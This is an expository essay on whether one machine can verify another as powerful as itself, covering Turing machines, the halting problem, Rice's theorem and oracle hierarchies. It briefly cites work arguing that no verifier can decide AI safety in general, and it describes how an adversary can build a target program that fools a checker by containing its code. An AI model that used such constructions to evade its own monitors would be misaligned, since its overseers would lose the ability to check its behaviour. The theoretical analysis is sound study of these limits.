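# Can a machine verify a system as powerful as itself?

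## Programs, properties and what counts as checking

Program verification means establishing, from a description of a program, what the program will do when it runs. People have long used machines for part of this work, which raises the question of whether a machine can determine what another machine will do when the other is at least as powerful as itself. Logicians answered some versions of this question in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. It became a practical question as well when AI developers began using AI systems to test other AI systems.

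Suppose a company wants to install a program that manages its files. The program may copy, move and compress files, but it must never erase the backup archive. Before installation, a second program receives the full text of the first and must decide whether it will ever erase the archive. The second program is the *checker*, the first is the *target*, and erasing the archive is the *forbidden action*. The checker's task is difficult because the target may run for years, and the company wants an answer before it starts.

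### Turing machines and the universal machine

Proving anything about all programs requires an exact definition of a program. Computer scientists still use the one Alan Turing gave in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine works on an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol from a finite set. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many internal states and scans one square. Its program is a finite table of rules. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state. Because the rules determine every step, a machine that starts twice from the same tape does the same thing both times.

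In this setting an action in the outside world becomes a symbol on the tape. Let the symbol X stand for the command that erases the archive. The company then wants to know whether the target will ever print X, and this is almost exactly a problem that Turing posed: to determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether the machine ever prints a given symbol. (He also proved that no machine can determine this for every target.)

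The following target is small enough to inspect by eye. It adapts a four-rule machine that writes 0101… forever, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry. The only change is the X in the second rule. An unused square counts as 0.

| State | Scanned symbol | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q1 | 1 | X | right | q2 |
| q2 | 0 | 1 | right | q1 |
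| q2 | 1 | 1 | right | q1 |

If this target starts in state q1 on an unused tape, it writes 0, moves right, writes 1, moves right, and repeats these steps forever. Each move takes it to an unused square, which holds 0, so the rule that prints X never applies. But if the starting square already holds a 1, the target prints X first.

A rule table is a finite piece of text, and Turing relied heavily on this fact. In his notation, D followed by n A's stands for state n, D followed by n C's stands for symbol n, and L, R or N gives the move. The first rule of the small target becomes DADDRDAA. Semicolons join the encoded rules, and the whole program can then be written on a tape as data for another machine.

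The universal machine's tape begins with the encoded rules of a target machine. To the right of the rules, it keeps a record of the target's tape contents, head position and current state. The universal machine takes the state and scanned symbol from the latest record and checks them against each rule in turn until one matches. It marks what the matching rule prescribes, writes a new record with the change made, and starts again. These steps involve only copying, comparing and marking letters, and one fixed table is enough for any target. A computer that loads and runs a program works on the same principle.

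So a checker can at least run any target from its text, one step at a time. The checker is also a program with a text, and a target may contain that text and run it.

### Deciding, recognising and certifying

The obvious checker runs the target on a universal machine and waits for it to print X. If X appears, the checker stops and returns yes. This checker *recognises* the targets that perform the forbidden action, meaning that it stops with yes exactly when the true answer is yes. If a target never prints X and never stops, the checker never stops either, and the company gets no answer. After a billion steps without a verdict, the company can't tell whether the target is harmless or will print X at step two billion.

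To *decide* the question, a checker must stop with the correct yes or no for every target in the class under consideration. MIT's lecture slides *Turing Machines* include two small machines that differ in this respect. Both accept only the string 0. The deciding machine halts and rejects every other string, while the recognising machine, given 00 for example, moves its head back and forth at the end of the string forever.

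Much of the difficulty comes from requiring one checker to be correct for every target in the class. For any single target, a correct checker trivially exists, because either the program that always returns yes or the program that always returns no will do, even if nobody can tell which.

The company wants to approve good programs as well as catch bad ones, so the property to check is that the target, started on an unused tape, never prints X. A checker is *sound* if it never approves a target that lacks the property, and *complete* if it approves every target that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A more useful sound checker reads the target's rule table and approves the target if no rule prints X. Its approvals are always right, because a machine without such a rule cannot print X. But it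 is incomplete, because it rejects the small target above, which never prints X when started on an unused tape. A checker that is sound and complete and always stops decides the property. A recogniser is also sound and complete, but it may run for ever on targets that lack the property.

A checker can be given a *certificate*, which is finite evidence for a claim that the checker can test in a bounded number of steps. If the claim is that a target prints X, the certificate can be a record of the run. MIT's slides define acceptance through such a record, a list of configurations that begins with the starting position, proceeds by one legal step at a time and ends in the accepting state. For the small target on a tape that begins 001, four configurations are enough: the start and the positions after writing 0, 1 and X. The checker compares each configuration with the one before it and doesn't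 have to search for anything.

No finite list of steps covers an endless run, so the claim that a target never prints X needs another kind of evidence. One kind is a statement that is true at the start, that every applicable rule keeps true, and that rules out X. For the small target on an unused tape, one such statement is "the scanned square and every square to its right hold 0". It is true at the start. While it is true, only the two rules for a scanned 0 can apply; both move right, which keeps it true, and neither prints X. A checker can check this argument in a few steps. The run of any target that prints X is a certificate that it does, but the definitions don't guarantee that every harmless target has a certificate that it is harmless.

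### Text, behaviour and the scope of a verdict

The checker that searches the rule table for X tests a property of the target's text, but the company cares about the target's behaviour. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program does, so two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. In his paper, Turing encoded a machine that writes 0101… as a 47-digit number. He then added a line to its table that never applies, which gave a 58-digit number for a machine with the same output. Only the first version has the textual property "has a description of fewer than 50 digits". "Never prints X" is a semantic property, so it must be true of both versions or neither.

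A checker can test simple textual properties by reading to the end of the text, but these properties may be poor guides to behaviour. In an ordinary programming language, a search for the erase command would not be sound, because a program can assemble the command from fragments while it runs, or fetch another program and run that. The universal machine is the extreme case, because its own table contains no information about which target it will run next.

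People who talk about "checking a system" may also have jobs of very different sizes in mind. Judging one output is the smallest. If the target produces a finished batch of commands and nothing executes until the checker has looked through it, the checker needs only to search the batch for X and can ignore the target's program altogether. (If the output is itself a program, the job may grow again, since the company will want to know what that program would do.)

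To judge one run, the checker fixes the starting tape and follows what the target does from there. Simulation settles what happens in the first million steps, or in however many the checker has time to simulate, but it may not settle what happens in the whole run, which may never end. Turing's printing problem concerns a single run from a blank tape, so the difficulty does not come only from the number of possible inputs.

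A verdict on everything a program could ever do has to cover every starting tape, with no limit on running time. The small target is harmless on a blank tape however long it runs, but it prints X on every tape that has a 1 in an odd-numbered square, counting rightwards from the start. Repeating the blank-tape test a thousand times would not reveal this, because every run would be the same. If a program takes instructions as it runs, the verdict also has to hold for every possible sequence of instructions. Turing mentioned "choice machines", which halt at certain points until an outside operator makes a choice, but he set them aside. Ordinary testing samples some runs, and a clean record is direct evidence about those runs only. Conclusions about untested runs require an argument about how they resemble the tested ones.

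### Three meanings of power

"As powerful as the checker" can mean at least three things, and a theorem about one of them need not hold for the others.

Power may mean the range of questions that a machine can answer, given unlimited time and tape. A finite automaton, which has internal states but no tape to write on, is less powerful in this sense than a Turing machine. According to MIT's slides, no single finite automaton can run all finite automata from their descriptions. A Turing machine can, and it can also decide whether a given finite automaton accepts a given string. To study machines more powerful than Turing machines, logicians imagine adding an *oracle*, a component that correctly answers every question of one fixed kind in a single step.

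An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight, to reach a result in finitely many steps. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every such method. The thesis is not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion, and Turing called the arguments for it "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Much of the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that every attempt to define effective calculation exactly has picked out the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that such agreement does not rule out a systematic error. The objection is logically fair, but no one has produced an effective method that a Turing machine cannot carry out. The original thesis does not address whether some exotic physical device could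 compute more.

By this measure, a phone and a data centre are equally powerful if each can get more storage whenever it needs it. Any program that runs on one will run on the other, and either can simulate the other given a description of it.

The phone and the data centre are unequal if power means time and memory. A checker on the phone may have to give up on a target that the data centre finishes within hours. The gap between what a machine can compute in principle and in practice has no limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A proof that some checker decides a property may therefore be of no use to the company, whereas a proof that no Turing machine decides it applies to every computer that a Turing machine can simulate.

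Power may also mean the length of a machine's program. A longer program can hold more information, such as a table of ready-made answers. A fair count has to include the text on the tape as well as the rule table, because some universal machines have very few states and symbols but can run any program written on their tapes.

Target programs of the same length can also have very different running times. Suppose one target counts to 10^10 and then prints X, and another, with exactly as many characters, counts to 10^99 and then prints X. At a billion counts a second, a checker that simulates its targets would reach the first program's X in ten seconds, but reaching the second's would take more than 10^70 times the present age of the universe. A checker that can reason about simple counting loops can quickly tell from the text that both programs print X, since a count to a fixed number must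 end and the next instruction prints X.

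## The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A checker that can analyze counting loops decides more cases than one that only runs the programs it checks, and a checker that can also use some number theory would decide still more. No number of such improvements will produce a checker that decides every case. The proof takes only a few lines, although about sixteen years passed between its first version and the one that students now learn.

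### From circle-free machines to halting

Turing intended his machines to print the binary digits of a number forever, not to stop, so he classified them by whether they do this. A *circle-free* machine prints infinitely many 0s and 1s, while a *circular* machine prints only finitely many, because it either gets stuck or keeps moving without printing any more 0s or 1s. Turing proved that no machine can tell, from the description of an arbitrary machine, which kind it is.

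The proof supposes that a checker for circle-freeness exists and builds a machine, H, that uses it. H treats each positive integer in turn as the encoded description of a machine. If the checker's verdict is "circular", H moves on. If the verdict is "circle-free", and this is, say, the fifth circle-free machine so far, H runs the machine until it has printed five digits and then prints the fifth. Each of these steps ends, so H prints digits forever and is circle-free. But H eventually reaches the number that encodes H itself. The verdict "circular" would be false, because H is circle-free. If the verdict is "circle-free", H has to run a copy of itself up to the digit it needs to print next, and that copy has to run another copy up to the same digit, and so on without end. H never prints that digit, so it is circular and this verdict is false too.

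(A shorter proof was available to him. He avoided it because it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong".)

From this he derived the theorem about printing a given symbol, which is the company's question about its archive. The proof assumes a checker that can determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0. For any machine M, we can write a variant that replaces the first 0 M prints with another mark, a second variant that replaces the first two, and so on. M prints infinitely many 0s exactly when every variant still prints a 0. A machine G uses the checker to test the variants one after another, and prints a 0 only if it finds a variant that never prints a 0. Applying the checker to G therefore determines whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s, and the two answers together determine whether M is circle-free. Since no machine can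 determine that, the checker cannot exist.

Textbooks often credit Turing's 1936 paper with the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not appear in the paper. They trace the familiar statement and proof to a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name to Martin Davis's *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958). Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, found the name in print a year earlier, in a book by Hartley Rogers, who had seen Davis's manuscript. Lucas considers it incorrect to credit Turing with the result. Hamkins and Nenu think it fair to say he "essentially proved" it, because anyone can convert a question about printing into one about halting, and vice versa. The company can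 ignore the dispute, since Turing certainly proved the theorem about printing.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose that someone has written a checker `halts(p, x)`, which returns yes if program p stops on input x and no if it runs forever. The following program uses it:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes:
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

`contrary` takes the text of a program p and calls the checker to determine what p would do when given its own text as input. A program's own text is a valid input. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own source code.

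When `contrary` runs on its own text, its first line calls `halts` to check whether that same run will stop. If `halts` returns yes, `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns no, `contrary` stops, so `halts` is wrong either way. The rest of `contrary` is ordinary code, so `halts` cannot exist.

The argument is called diagonal because it uses the diagonal of an imagined table. The table has a row for every program and a column for every program's text, and each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. The diagonal cells record whether each program stops on its own text. `contrary` does the opposite of what each diagonal cell records, so its row would differ from the first row in the first cell, from the second row in the second cell, and so on. Its row would therefore match none of the rows in the table, even though the table lists every program.

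Christopher Strachey (1965) gave an even shorter version of the argument in a letter to *The Computer Journal* titled "An impossible program". Turing had explained a proof to him in 1953, but he had forgotten the details. Strachey's routine P takes no input. It runs the checker on itself, goes back to the start if the checker reports that P terminates, and returns if the checker reports that it doesn't. P must be able to refer to itself, which programming languages allow by letting a routine use its own name. For Turing machines, a theorem of Kleene's guarantees that a program can be written with access to its own text.

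### What the argument assumes

The contradiction requires all four of these assumptions: the checker always answers, it is right about every program, a target program can contain a copy of the checker, and that target can do the opposite of the checker's verdict.

A checker that doesn't always have to answer can recognise halting by running the target program and returning yes if it stops. Using this checker inside `contrary` causes no contradiction. The checker simulates `contrary`, which calls the checker, which simulates `contrary` again, so the checker never returns an answer. `contrary` therefore runs forever, and the checker has not returned a wrong answer about it.

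*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that a sound checker, which never gives a false approval, must leave some harmless targets unapproved. For any such checker, one can build a target that searches for the checker's approval of that same target and prints X if it finds it. An approval would make the target print X, so the approval would be false. A sound checker therefore never approves the target, which searches forever without printing X. Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can see that the target is harmless. Pérez-Acle built such targets for four simple sound checkers, one of which approves a program only if its text does not contain the forbidden operation. None of the four approved the target built for it, and none of the targets performed the operation within 100,000 steps.

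Suppose instead that the checker always answers but may sometimes be wrong. One such checker simulates the target for a billion steps and returns "never stops" if the target is still running. It is wrong only about programs that stop after more than a billion steps. A better checker could correct some of these mistakes, but any checker that always answers misjudges infinitely many programs. If it misjudged only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for those programs would produce the perfect checker that the diagonal argument rules out.

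Letting the checker flip coins does not help either. Pérez-Acle notes that a randomised checker that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program could be converted into a deterministic one that is always right. The deterministic checker tries all possible sequences of flips until one verdict accounts for more than half of the total probability.

The proof depends on equal power because `contrary` contains a copy of the checker. It can exist only if the kind of program being checked can run the checker. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a target built to fool a verifier of AI models, which must be at least as powerful as the verifier because it contains the verifier's code. The target doesn't need to be able to answer any question that the checker can't. `contrary` is only a few lines longer than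 the checker inside it, and it gets all its information about itself from the checker.

The argument fails if the targets are finite automata, which have no tape to write on. A Turing machine can decide whether a finite automaton can ever reach a given state by tracing the finitely many transitions between its states. No finite automaton can run an arbitrary Turing machine, so none can do what `contrary` does. Hamkins and Nenu observe that, for almost any notion of computation, the argument shows that no procedure computable in that sense decides halting for all programs of the same kind. It therefore applies even to machines with oracles, when the targets have the same oracle.

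The essay *the Halting Problem* argues that the inconsistency arises only when the checker and its targets share a programming language, so a checker in a second language might succeed. But a new language helps only if it can express something that the first cannot. If the targets are in Python and the checker is in C, a Python program can include a C interpreter and use it to run the checker. By the Church-Turing thesis, a Python program can also run any other checker that follows an effective method.

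Keeping the checker's text secret would not help either. Secrecy may stop an adversary from writing `contrary` on purpose, but the theorem covers all programs, including those nobody has written.

The remaining assumption is that the target can make the verdict false. If the two branches of `contrary` are swapped, so that it stops when the checker returns yes and loops when it returns no, either verdict will be right. The reversal need not be explicit. Turing's H contains no instruction to do the opposite, but it falsifies whichever verdict it receives. The verdict must, however, be about something the target still controls. A target can run a copy of a checker that searches rule tables for X, and so obtain that checker's verdict on its own table, but nothing it does afterwards will change the table. A checker for a textual property can therefore be perfect even when its targets contain it.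 Similarly, if the company installs a guard that blocks every erase command, the archive survives even if a target obtains the verdict and acts to reverse it, because the guard can block the command without predicting it.

### From one question to all questions about behaviour

The company does not care whether its file manager stops. To see that its own question is just as hard, take any program p and any input x, and write this target:

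```
target:
    simulate p on x, with another symbol wherever p would print X
    print X
```

Given a program p and an input x, we can write a target program whose first line simulates p on x and whose second line erases the archive. If p halts on x, the target erases the archive. If p runs forever, the target never reaches its second line. We can write the target mechanically without running it, so a checker that could decide whether any given program ever erases the archive could also decide whether any given program halts. Since no checker can decide the second question for every program, none can decide the first.

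An argument of this form, called a *reduction*, turns each case of a problem known to be unsolvable into a case of the new problem. Pérez-Acle describes the target as a plan to solve a puzzle and then open a safe. Others have used the same construction to argue that no one can verify the safety of AI systems in general.

Conversely, deciding whether a target prints X reduces to deciding whether a program halts. We can alter the target so that it stops when it would print X and loops forever when it would otherwise have stopped. The altered target halts exactly when the original prints X. Printing and halting are therefore equally hard to decide, as Lucas shows in detail, although a particular program may do one without the other.

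The first reduction does not depend on X being harmful or being a single symbol. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the general theorem that no checker can decide any *nontrivial* semantic property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

The usual proof today is shorter than his. Let S be a nontrivial semantic property, and let `silent` be a program that runs forever on every input without producing anything. Suppose first that `silent` lacks S. Since S is nontrivial, some program q has it. For any program p and input x, write the following program:

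```
combined(y):
    simulate p on x, discarding anything it prints
    do whatever q does on y
```

If p stops on x, `combined` behaves like q after a delay, so it has S. If p runs forever, `combined` never produces anything, just like `silent`, so it lacks S. A checker that decides S would therefore decide halting. If `silent` has S, the same argument applies to the property of lacking S, because swapping the yes and no answers of a checker for one property gives a checker for the other.

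The proof works because S is semantic, meaning that it depends only on a program's behaviour. Behaviour here includes what a program produces but not how long it takes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover properties such as "has fewer than fifty digits" or "answers a given input within a thousand steps". A checker can decide the first by counting the program's digits and the second by running the program for a thousand steps.

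One might suspect that programs which run forever cause all the trouble, and that the theorem would fail if every target were certain to stop. Rice closed off this possibility too. He considered the set of values that a program returns over all its inputs, and showed that no nontrivial property of this set is decidable even for programs that stop on every input. Restricting the targets further, to the *primitive recursive* functions, does not help. (These are functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.)

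A small program illustrates why. Given a number n, it runs p on x for n steps and returns 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. It stops on every input, and it is easy to check what it does with any particular n. But it returns 1 for some n exactly when p stops on x. A checker that could always tell whether such a program ever returns 1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Violations and compliance

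If a property is undecidable, so is its opposite, because a checker that decides one also decides the other. But the company's prospects differ for the two kinds of target. It can recognise every target that erases the archive, because it can run the target and wait for the erasure. Can any checker, however slow, recognise every target that never erases it?

Suppose a checker could eventually approve every harmless target, meaning one that never prints X, and no others. The company could run it alongside the simulator, alternating one step of each. If the target ever prints X, the simulator will detect it. Otherwise, the checker will eventually approve the target. The company could then always decide whether a target ever prints X, which is impossible. So no checker can recognise exactly the harmless targets, and any checker that approves only harmless targets will never approve some of them,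 however long the user waits.

The same limit applies to certificates. Suppose a system of certificates covered every harmless target and no others, and a machine could test whether each certificate was valid. A checker could then go through all finite texts, in order of length, until it found a valid certificate for its target. That search would recognise the harmless targets, which the limit rules out. Any system with trustworthy certificates therefore leaves some harmless targets without one. Pérez-Acle shows that it leaves out infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, one could add them to the system as a list and cover every harmless target.

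A checker can detect some endless runs. If a machine returns to an earlier configuration, with the same state, head position and tape contents, it must repeat the same steps forever. Hamkins and Nenu remark that a checker can recognise both halting and repetition, so the difficulty lies with runs that neither halt nor repeat. Some of these are still easy to settle individually. The small target that writes 0101… never repeats a configuration, because its tape keeps filling up, but a one-line argument proves it harmless on an unused tape.

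No checker can recognise the side of a semantic property that `silent` is on. When p runs forever, `combined` behaves like `silent`, so a checker that recognised that side would also recognise the programs that never halt, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle states this rule for any norm about visible behaviour. A program that never does anything complies with a prohibition, so no checker can recognise compliance with one.

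The silent program violates a duty such as "eventually answer every request". Violations of this duty can't always be recognised, because a program that has not answered yet may still be working. Compliance can't always be recognised either. Suppose a program, on receiving request number n, runs p on x for n steps, then answers if p is still running but loops forever if p has stopped. This program answers every request exactly when p never stops. So no method, including watching programs run, recognises all the programs that keep the duty, and none recognises all the programs that break it.

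### A program that waits for a counterexample

All of these proofs use programs written for the purpose. The next one consults no checker and simulates no other program, and a beginner could write it:

```
n = 4
repeat forever:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        print X
    n = n + 2
```

In the eighteenth century, Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, and according to Pérez-Acle there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. The five-line program prints X if the conjecture is false and is harmless if it is true. A checker that decided the company's question would therefore also settle the conjecture.

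Testing helps little, because it detects a violation only if one occurs within the step limit. Pérez-Acle ran a version of this program under step limits that rose from ten to a million. The program passed every time, and by the end it had examined every even number up to 2,000,004. A control program that searched for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million failed the test at step 1,001.

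No one knows whether the conjecture is false, provable, or true but unprovable from the axioms that mathematicians use. If it is false, simulation will eventually show it, though perhaps only after an impractically long time. If someone proves it, the proof can serve as a certificate that the program is harmless. If it is true but unprovable, no proof from those axioms can show that the program is harmless.

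The same method produces a program for a duty. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that searches for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and prints another digit each time it finds a new pair. It prints forever if there are infinitely many pairs, which is also an open question. Neither a long wait for the next digit nor the appearance of a new one would show whether there are more pairs to find.

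### Single programs and typical programs

The Goldbach program is decidable, as any single target is. Of two checkers, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no, one is right about it, though we don't know which. Pérez-Acle writes that no rulebook can certify the program unless someone proves the conjecture, which is too strong if taken literally. If the conjecture is true, a checker that has this one program on its list of approvals is sound, but nobody can currently justify putting it there.

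The theorem implies that every checker fails on some target, but not that all checkers fail on the same target. A target on which one checker fails may be easy for another. Any finite set of targets also has a correct checker, namely a table of answers. In presenting his theorem, Rice remarked that "special methods for particular functions" will of course exist.

The halting problem for a fixed program can be undecidable when it covers infinitely many inputs, but not when it covers only one. In his 1958 version, Davis fixed one machine and asked whether it stops from each possible starting position. If that machine is universal, the problem is as hard as the general one, because the starting tape can hold any program.

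The theorem also does not establish how often a checker will fail. One target on which a checker fails is enough to refute the claim that it decides a property, and the proof supplies that target without showing that it resembles anything people write. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, random programs that performed the forbidden operation usually did so within the first few steps, but programs written by people or by other machines may be very different. The Goldbach program is a hard case that is short and free of tricks. If a checker always answers, an adversary who has its text can use the diagonal argument to construct a target that it will misjudge.

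## Whether a more powerful checker helps: oracle machines

The diagonal argument works because a target can run the checker. An obvious remedy is to give the checker a component that no ordinary program can imitate, such as an oracle for an undecidable question. Targets without the oracle then cannot contain a working copy of the checker. A faster processor would not be enough, because a slower machine can run the same program given more time.

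### How an oracle machine works

Turing introduced oracles in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), two years after his paper on computable numbers. His *o-machine* has a finite rule table like an ordinary Turing machine, except that one state has no rules. When the machine enters that state, the oracle answers a yes-or-no question written as a marked string of symbols on the tape. The machine then moves to one state if the answer is yes and another if it is no.

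Turing's oracle answers questions of the form "for every number x, is there a number y for which a given calculation gives zero?" He showed that the question of whether an ordinary machine is circle-free has this form, so an o-machine can decide the problem that his 1936 paper had proved unsolvable for ordinary machines. He also put the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, into this form, so a single query would settle it.

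A simpler oracle is enough for the company's question about its archive. A *halting oracle* receives the text of an ordinary program, with its input if it has one, and returns yes if the program stops and no if it runs forever. With this oracle, the company's checker would take only a few lines:

```
check(target):
    q = target, altered to stop exactly when it would print X
    if halting_oracle(q) = yes:
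        return "prints X"
    else:
        return "never prints X"
```

This checker always stops and gives the correct answer for every ordinary target. It would settle Goldbach's conjecture with one query about the five-line program that searches for a counterexample.

Emil Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, used Turing's idea of an oracle to compare problems. Problem P reduces to problem Q if a machine working on P would always reach the right answer, given the right answer to every question about Q that arose along the way. Post noted that only finitely many questions can arise in a finite time, and that each may depend on the answers to earlier ones. He found the oracle picturesque but thought it more useful for developing a theory to reason about what would follow if the answers were supplied.

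On Post's reading, an oracle program is ordinary text plus an assumption about the oracle's answers. The text contains the instruction to query the oracle but not the answers, so it is finite, and a checker can take it as input like any other program.

### The diagonal argument with an oracle on both sides

Let A be any oracle that gives a fixed yes or no to each question, and call a program that may query it an A-program. Suppose that some A-program, `halts_A(p, x)`, decides for every A-program p and every input x whether p stops on x. Then someone can write this program:

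```
1  contrary_A(p):
2      if halts_A(p, p) = yes:
3          loop forever
4      else:
5          stop
```

Line 1 accepts the text of any A-program, including the text of `contrary_A` itself. Line 2 runs `halts_A`, which may query A, and `contrary_A` can do this because it has the same oracle. Line 2 always finishes because `halts_A` always returns an answer. Lines 3 to 5 make no queries, so a machine without an oracle could run them. `contrary_A` is therefore an A-program, and `halts_A` has to be right about it.

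When `contrary_A` runs on its own text, it does the opposite of the verdict in line 2, just as `contrary` did, so `halts_A` cannot exist. The argument does not depend on which questions A answers, so it rules out a perfect checker for A-programs whatever A is.

A checker with a halting oracle can't use the oracle to check `contrary_A`, because the oracle accepts only ordinary programs and `contrary_A` makes queries that no ordinary program can answer. A broader oracle that also accepted programs with a halting oracle would be a new A, and the proof would apply to programs that query it.

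Line 2 also shows that the few-line checker above avoids the contradiction because its targets have no oracle. An ordinary target can contain the checker's text, but it can't run that text past the first oracle query. The program that reverses the checker's verdicts still exists, but it needs an oracle, so it isn't one of the targets the checker has to judge.

Turing proved the corresponding result for circle-freeness, this time using the short proof he had avoided in 1936. Suppose an o-machine could pick out all the circle-free o-machines. Another o-machine could go through them in order and print, as its nth digit, the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. This machine prints digits forever, so it is also in the list, at some place K. Its Kth digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so no o-machine can pick out all the circle-free o-machines.

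The asymmetry between halting and running forever also survives. As Pérez-Acle shows for the halting oracle, a machine that has it can recognise which of its peers halt, because it can run them and answer their queries, but it cannot recognise the ones that never halt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the same argument to show that an oracle for overseeing AI agents cannot decide whether agents that may query it ever do harm. (Reflective oracles, which sometimes answer at random, avoid the contradiction by giving up the assumption of fixed answers.)

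### The Turing jump

Whether a given A-program halts is a yes-or-no question, so one can imagine another oracle that answers every such question. Logicians call this oracle the *Turing jump* of A and write it A′.

A machine with A′ can do everything that a machine with A can do. To find A's answer to a question, it writes an A-program that queries A, halts if the answer is yes, and loops forever if the answer is no. It then queries A′ to determine whether this program halts. A machine with A cannot compute A′, because it could then decide halting for all machines with A, which no such machine can do. The jump of an oracle is therefore always strictly harder to compute than the oracle.

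Repeating the jump produces a series of levels. Ordinary machines, which have no oracle, are at level 0. Machines at level 1 have the halting oracle and can decide halting for every ordinary program. Machines at level 2 have an oracle for the halting problem of level-1 machines, and so on.

A level-n machine can decide halting for any program written for a lower level, but not for all programs written for its own. Being one level above its targets does not guarantee that a checker can decide everything about them. For example, some questions about ordinary programs are undecidable even with a halting oracle.

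### Ranking properties by their quantifiers

The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks properties by the "there is" and "for every" phrases needed to state them. It starts from conditions that an ordinary machine can always test in finite time, such as "p has stopped after t steps". Putting "there is a t such that" before this condition gives "p stops", and putting "for every t" before "p has not printed X after t steps" gives "p never prints X".

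"p answers every request" means that for every request n, there is a t such that p has answered n within t steps, so it takes two quantifiers. Only changes between "for every" and "there is" count towards the rank. Two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge into one, because a single number can encode a pair of numbers. "p never prints X, whatever input it starts with" therefore has the same rank as "p never prints X on a blank tape", and checking a prohibition for every input needs no stronger oracle than checking it for one run.

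Logicians call a property Σn if they can state it with n alternating blocks of quantifiers beginning with "there is", and Πn if the blocks begin with "for every". By Post's theorem, a level-n machine can recognise exactly the Σn+1 properties and decide exactly those that are both Σn+1 and Πn+1. It can therefore decide every Σn or Πn property.

The proof for level 1 shows where the connection comes from. Take a property of the form "there is a u such that, for every v, condition Q holds". A level-1 machine can try u = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each u, it writes an ordinary program that searches for a v at which Q fails, and asks the halting oracle whether the search ever stops. If the search never stops, Q holds for every v, and the machine accepts.

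For the other direction, suppose a level-1 machine accepts some input. The accepting run is finite, so a finite transcript can contain all of it, including every query and answer. For each yes from the oracle, the transcript can also include a record of the queried program stopping. A no has no such record, but it means that for every v the queried program is still running after v steps. Acceptance therefore has the form "there is a transcript such that, for every v, checking it for v steps finds no error", which is Σ2.

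The table applies the theorem to five properties of ordinary programs. The last three columns give the lowest levels at which one machine can, respectively, recognise all programs that have the property, recognise all programs that lack it, and decide whether any given program has it.

| Property of program p | Statement | Form | Recognise "has it" | Recognise "lacks it" | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
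| Halts on a given input | There is a t such that p has stopped after t steps | Σ1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never performs the forbidden action | For every t, p has not printed X after t steps | Π1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers every input | For every n there is a t such that p has answered n within t steps | Π2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Computes the same function as program q | For every n and t there is a u such that any answer either program gives to n within t steps, the other gives within u steps | Π2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
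| Halts on all but finitely many inputs | There is an m such that for every n above m there is a t such that p has stopped on n within t steps | Σ3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The fourth row applies to software updates. Suppose the company has approved one version of its file manager and wants to approve the next by showing that it behaves identically. A halting oracle is not enough to decide this in general, although a level-1 machine could recognise every pair of versions that differ.

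The duty in the last row is more lenient than the one in the third, since it allows any finite number of failures, but it is harder to check. A single unanswered request shows that a program breaks the strict duty, whereas to show that it breaks the lenient one, a checker must establish that the failures never end.

### Why "never acts" needs one level and "always answers" needs two

A single query to a halting oracle replaces one endless wait. Whether a target ever prints X involves one such wait, so one query settles it. Whether a target answers every request involves a separate wait for each request. If answering a request means stopping on it, a level-1 checker can look for a failure like this:

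```
find_failure(target):
    n = 1
    repeat forever:
        if halting_oracle(target, n) = no:
            stop
        n = n + 1
```

If the target leaves some request unanswered, this search finds it. If the target answers every request, the search never ends, and the checker is in the same position as the company was when it simulated a harmless target.

The difference lies in what it takes to test each case, not in the number of cases. "Never prints X" also covers infinitely many steps, but an ordinary program can test each one. The search for an X is therefore an ordinary program, and the halting oracle can determine whether it stops. `find_failure` is a level-1 program because it queries the oracle in every round, and the halting oracle does not take level-1 programs as input.

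A cleverer level-1 checker might conceivably avoid this search. To see that none can, take any level-1 program M and write an ordinary program R that treats each request as a proposed transcript of M running and then stopping. In these transcripts, every yes from the oracle comes with a record of the queried program stopping. R handles a request as follows:

1. It checks that the transcript follows M's rules and that the records are correct. If it finds a mistake, it answers the request at once.
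2. Otherwise it runs, side by side, all the programs that never stop according to the transcript. It answers the request as soon as one of them stops.

If M never stops, any transcript that shows it stopping contains a mistake or a false "no", so R answers every request. If M stops, the true transcript contains neither, and R never answers the request that encodes it. A level-1 checker that could decide whether ordinary programs answer every request could therefore also decide whether level-1 programs halt, which the diagonal argument rules out.

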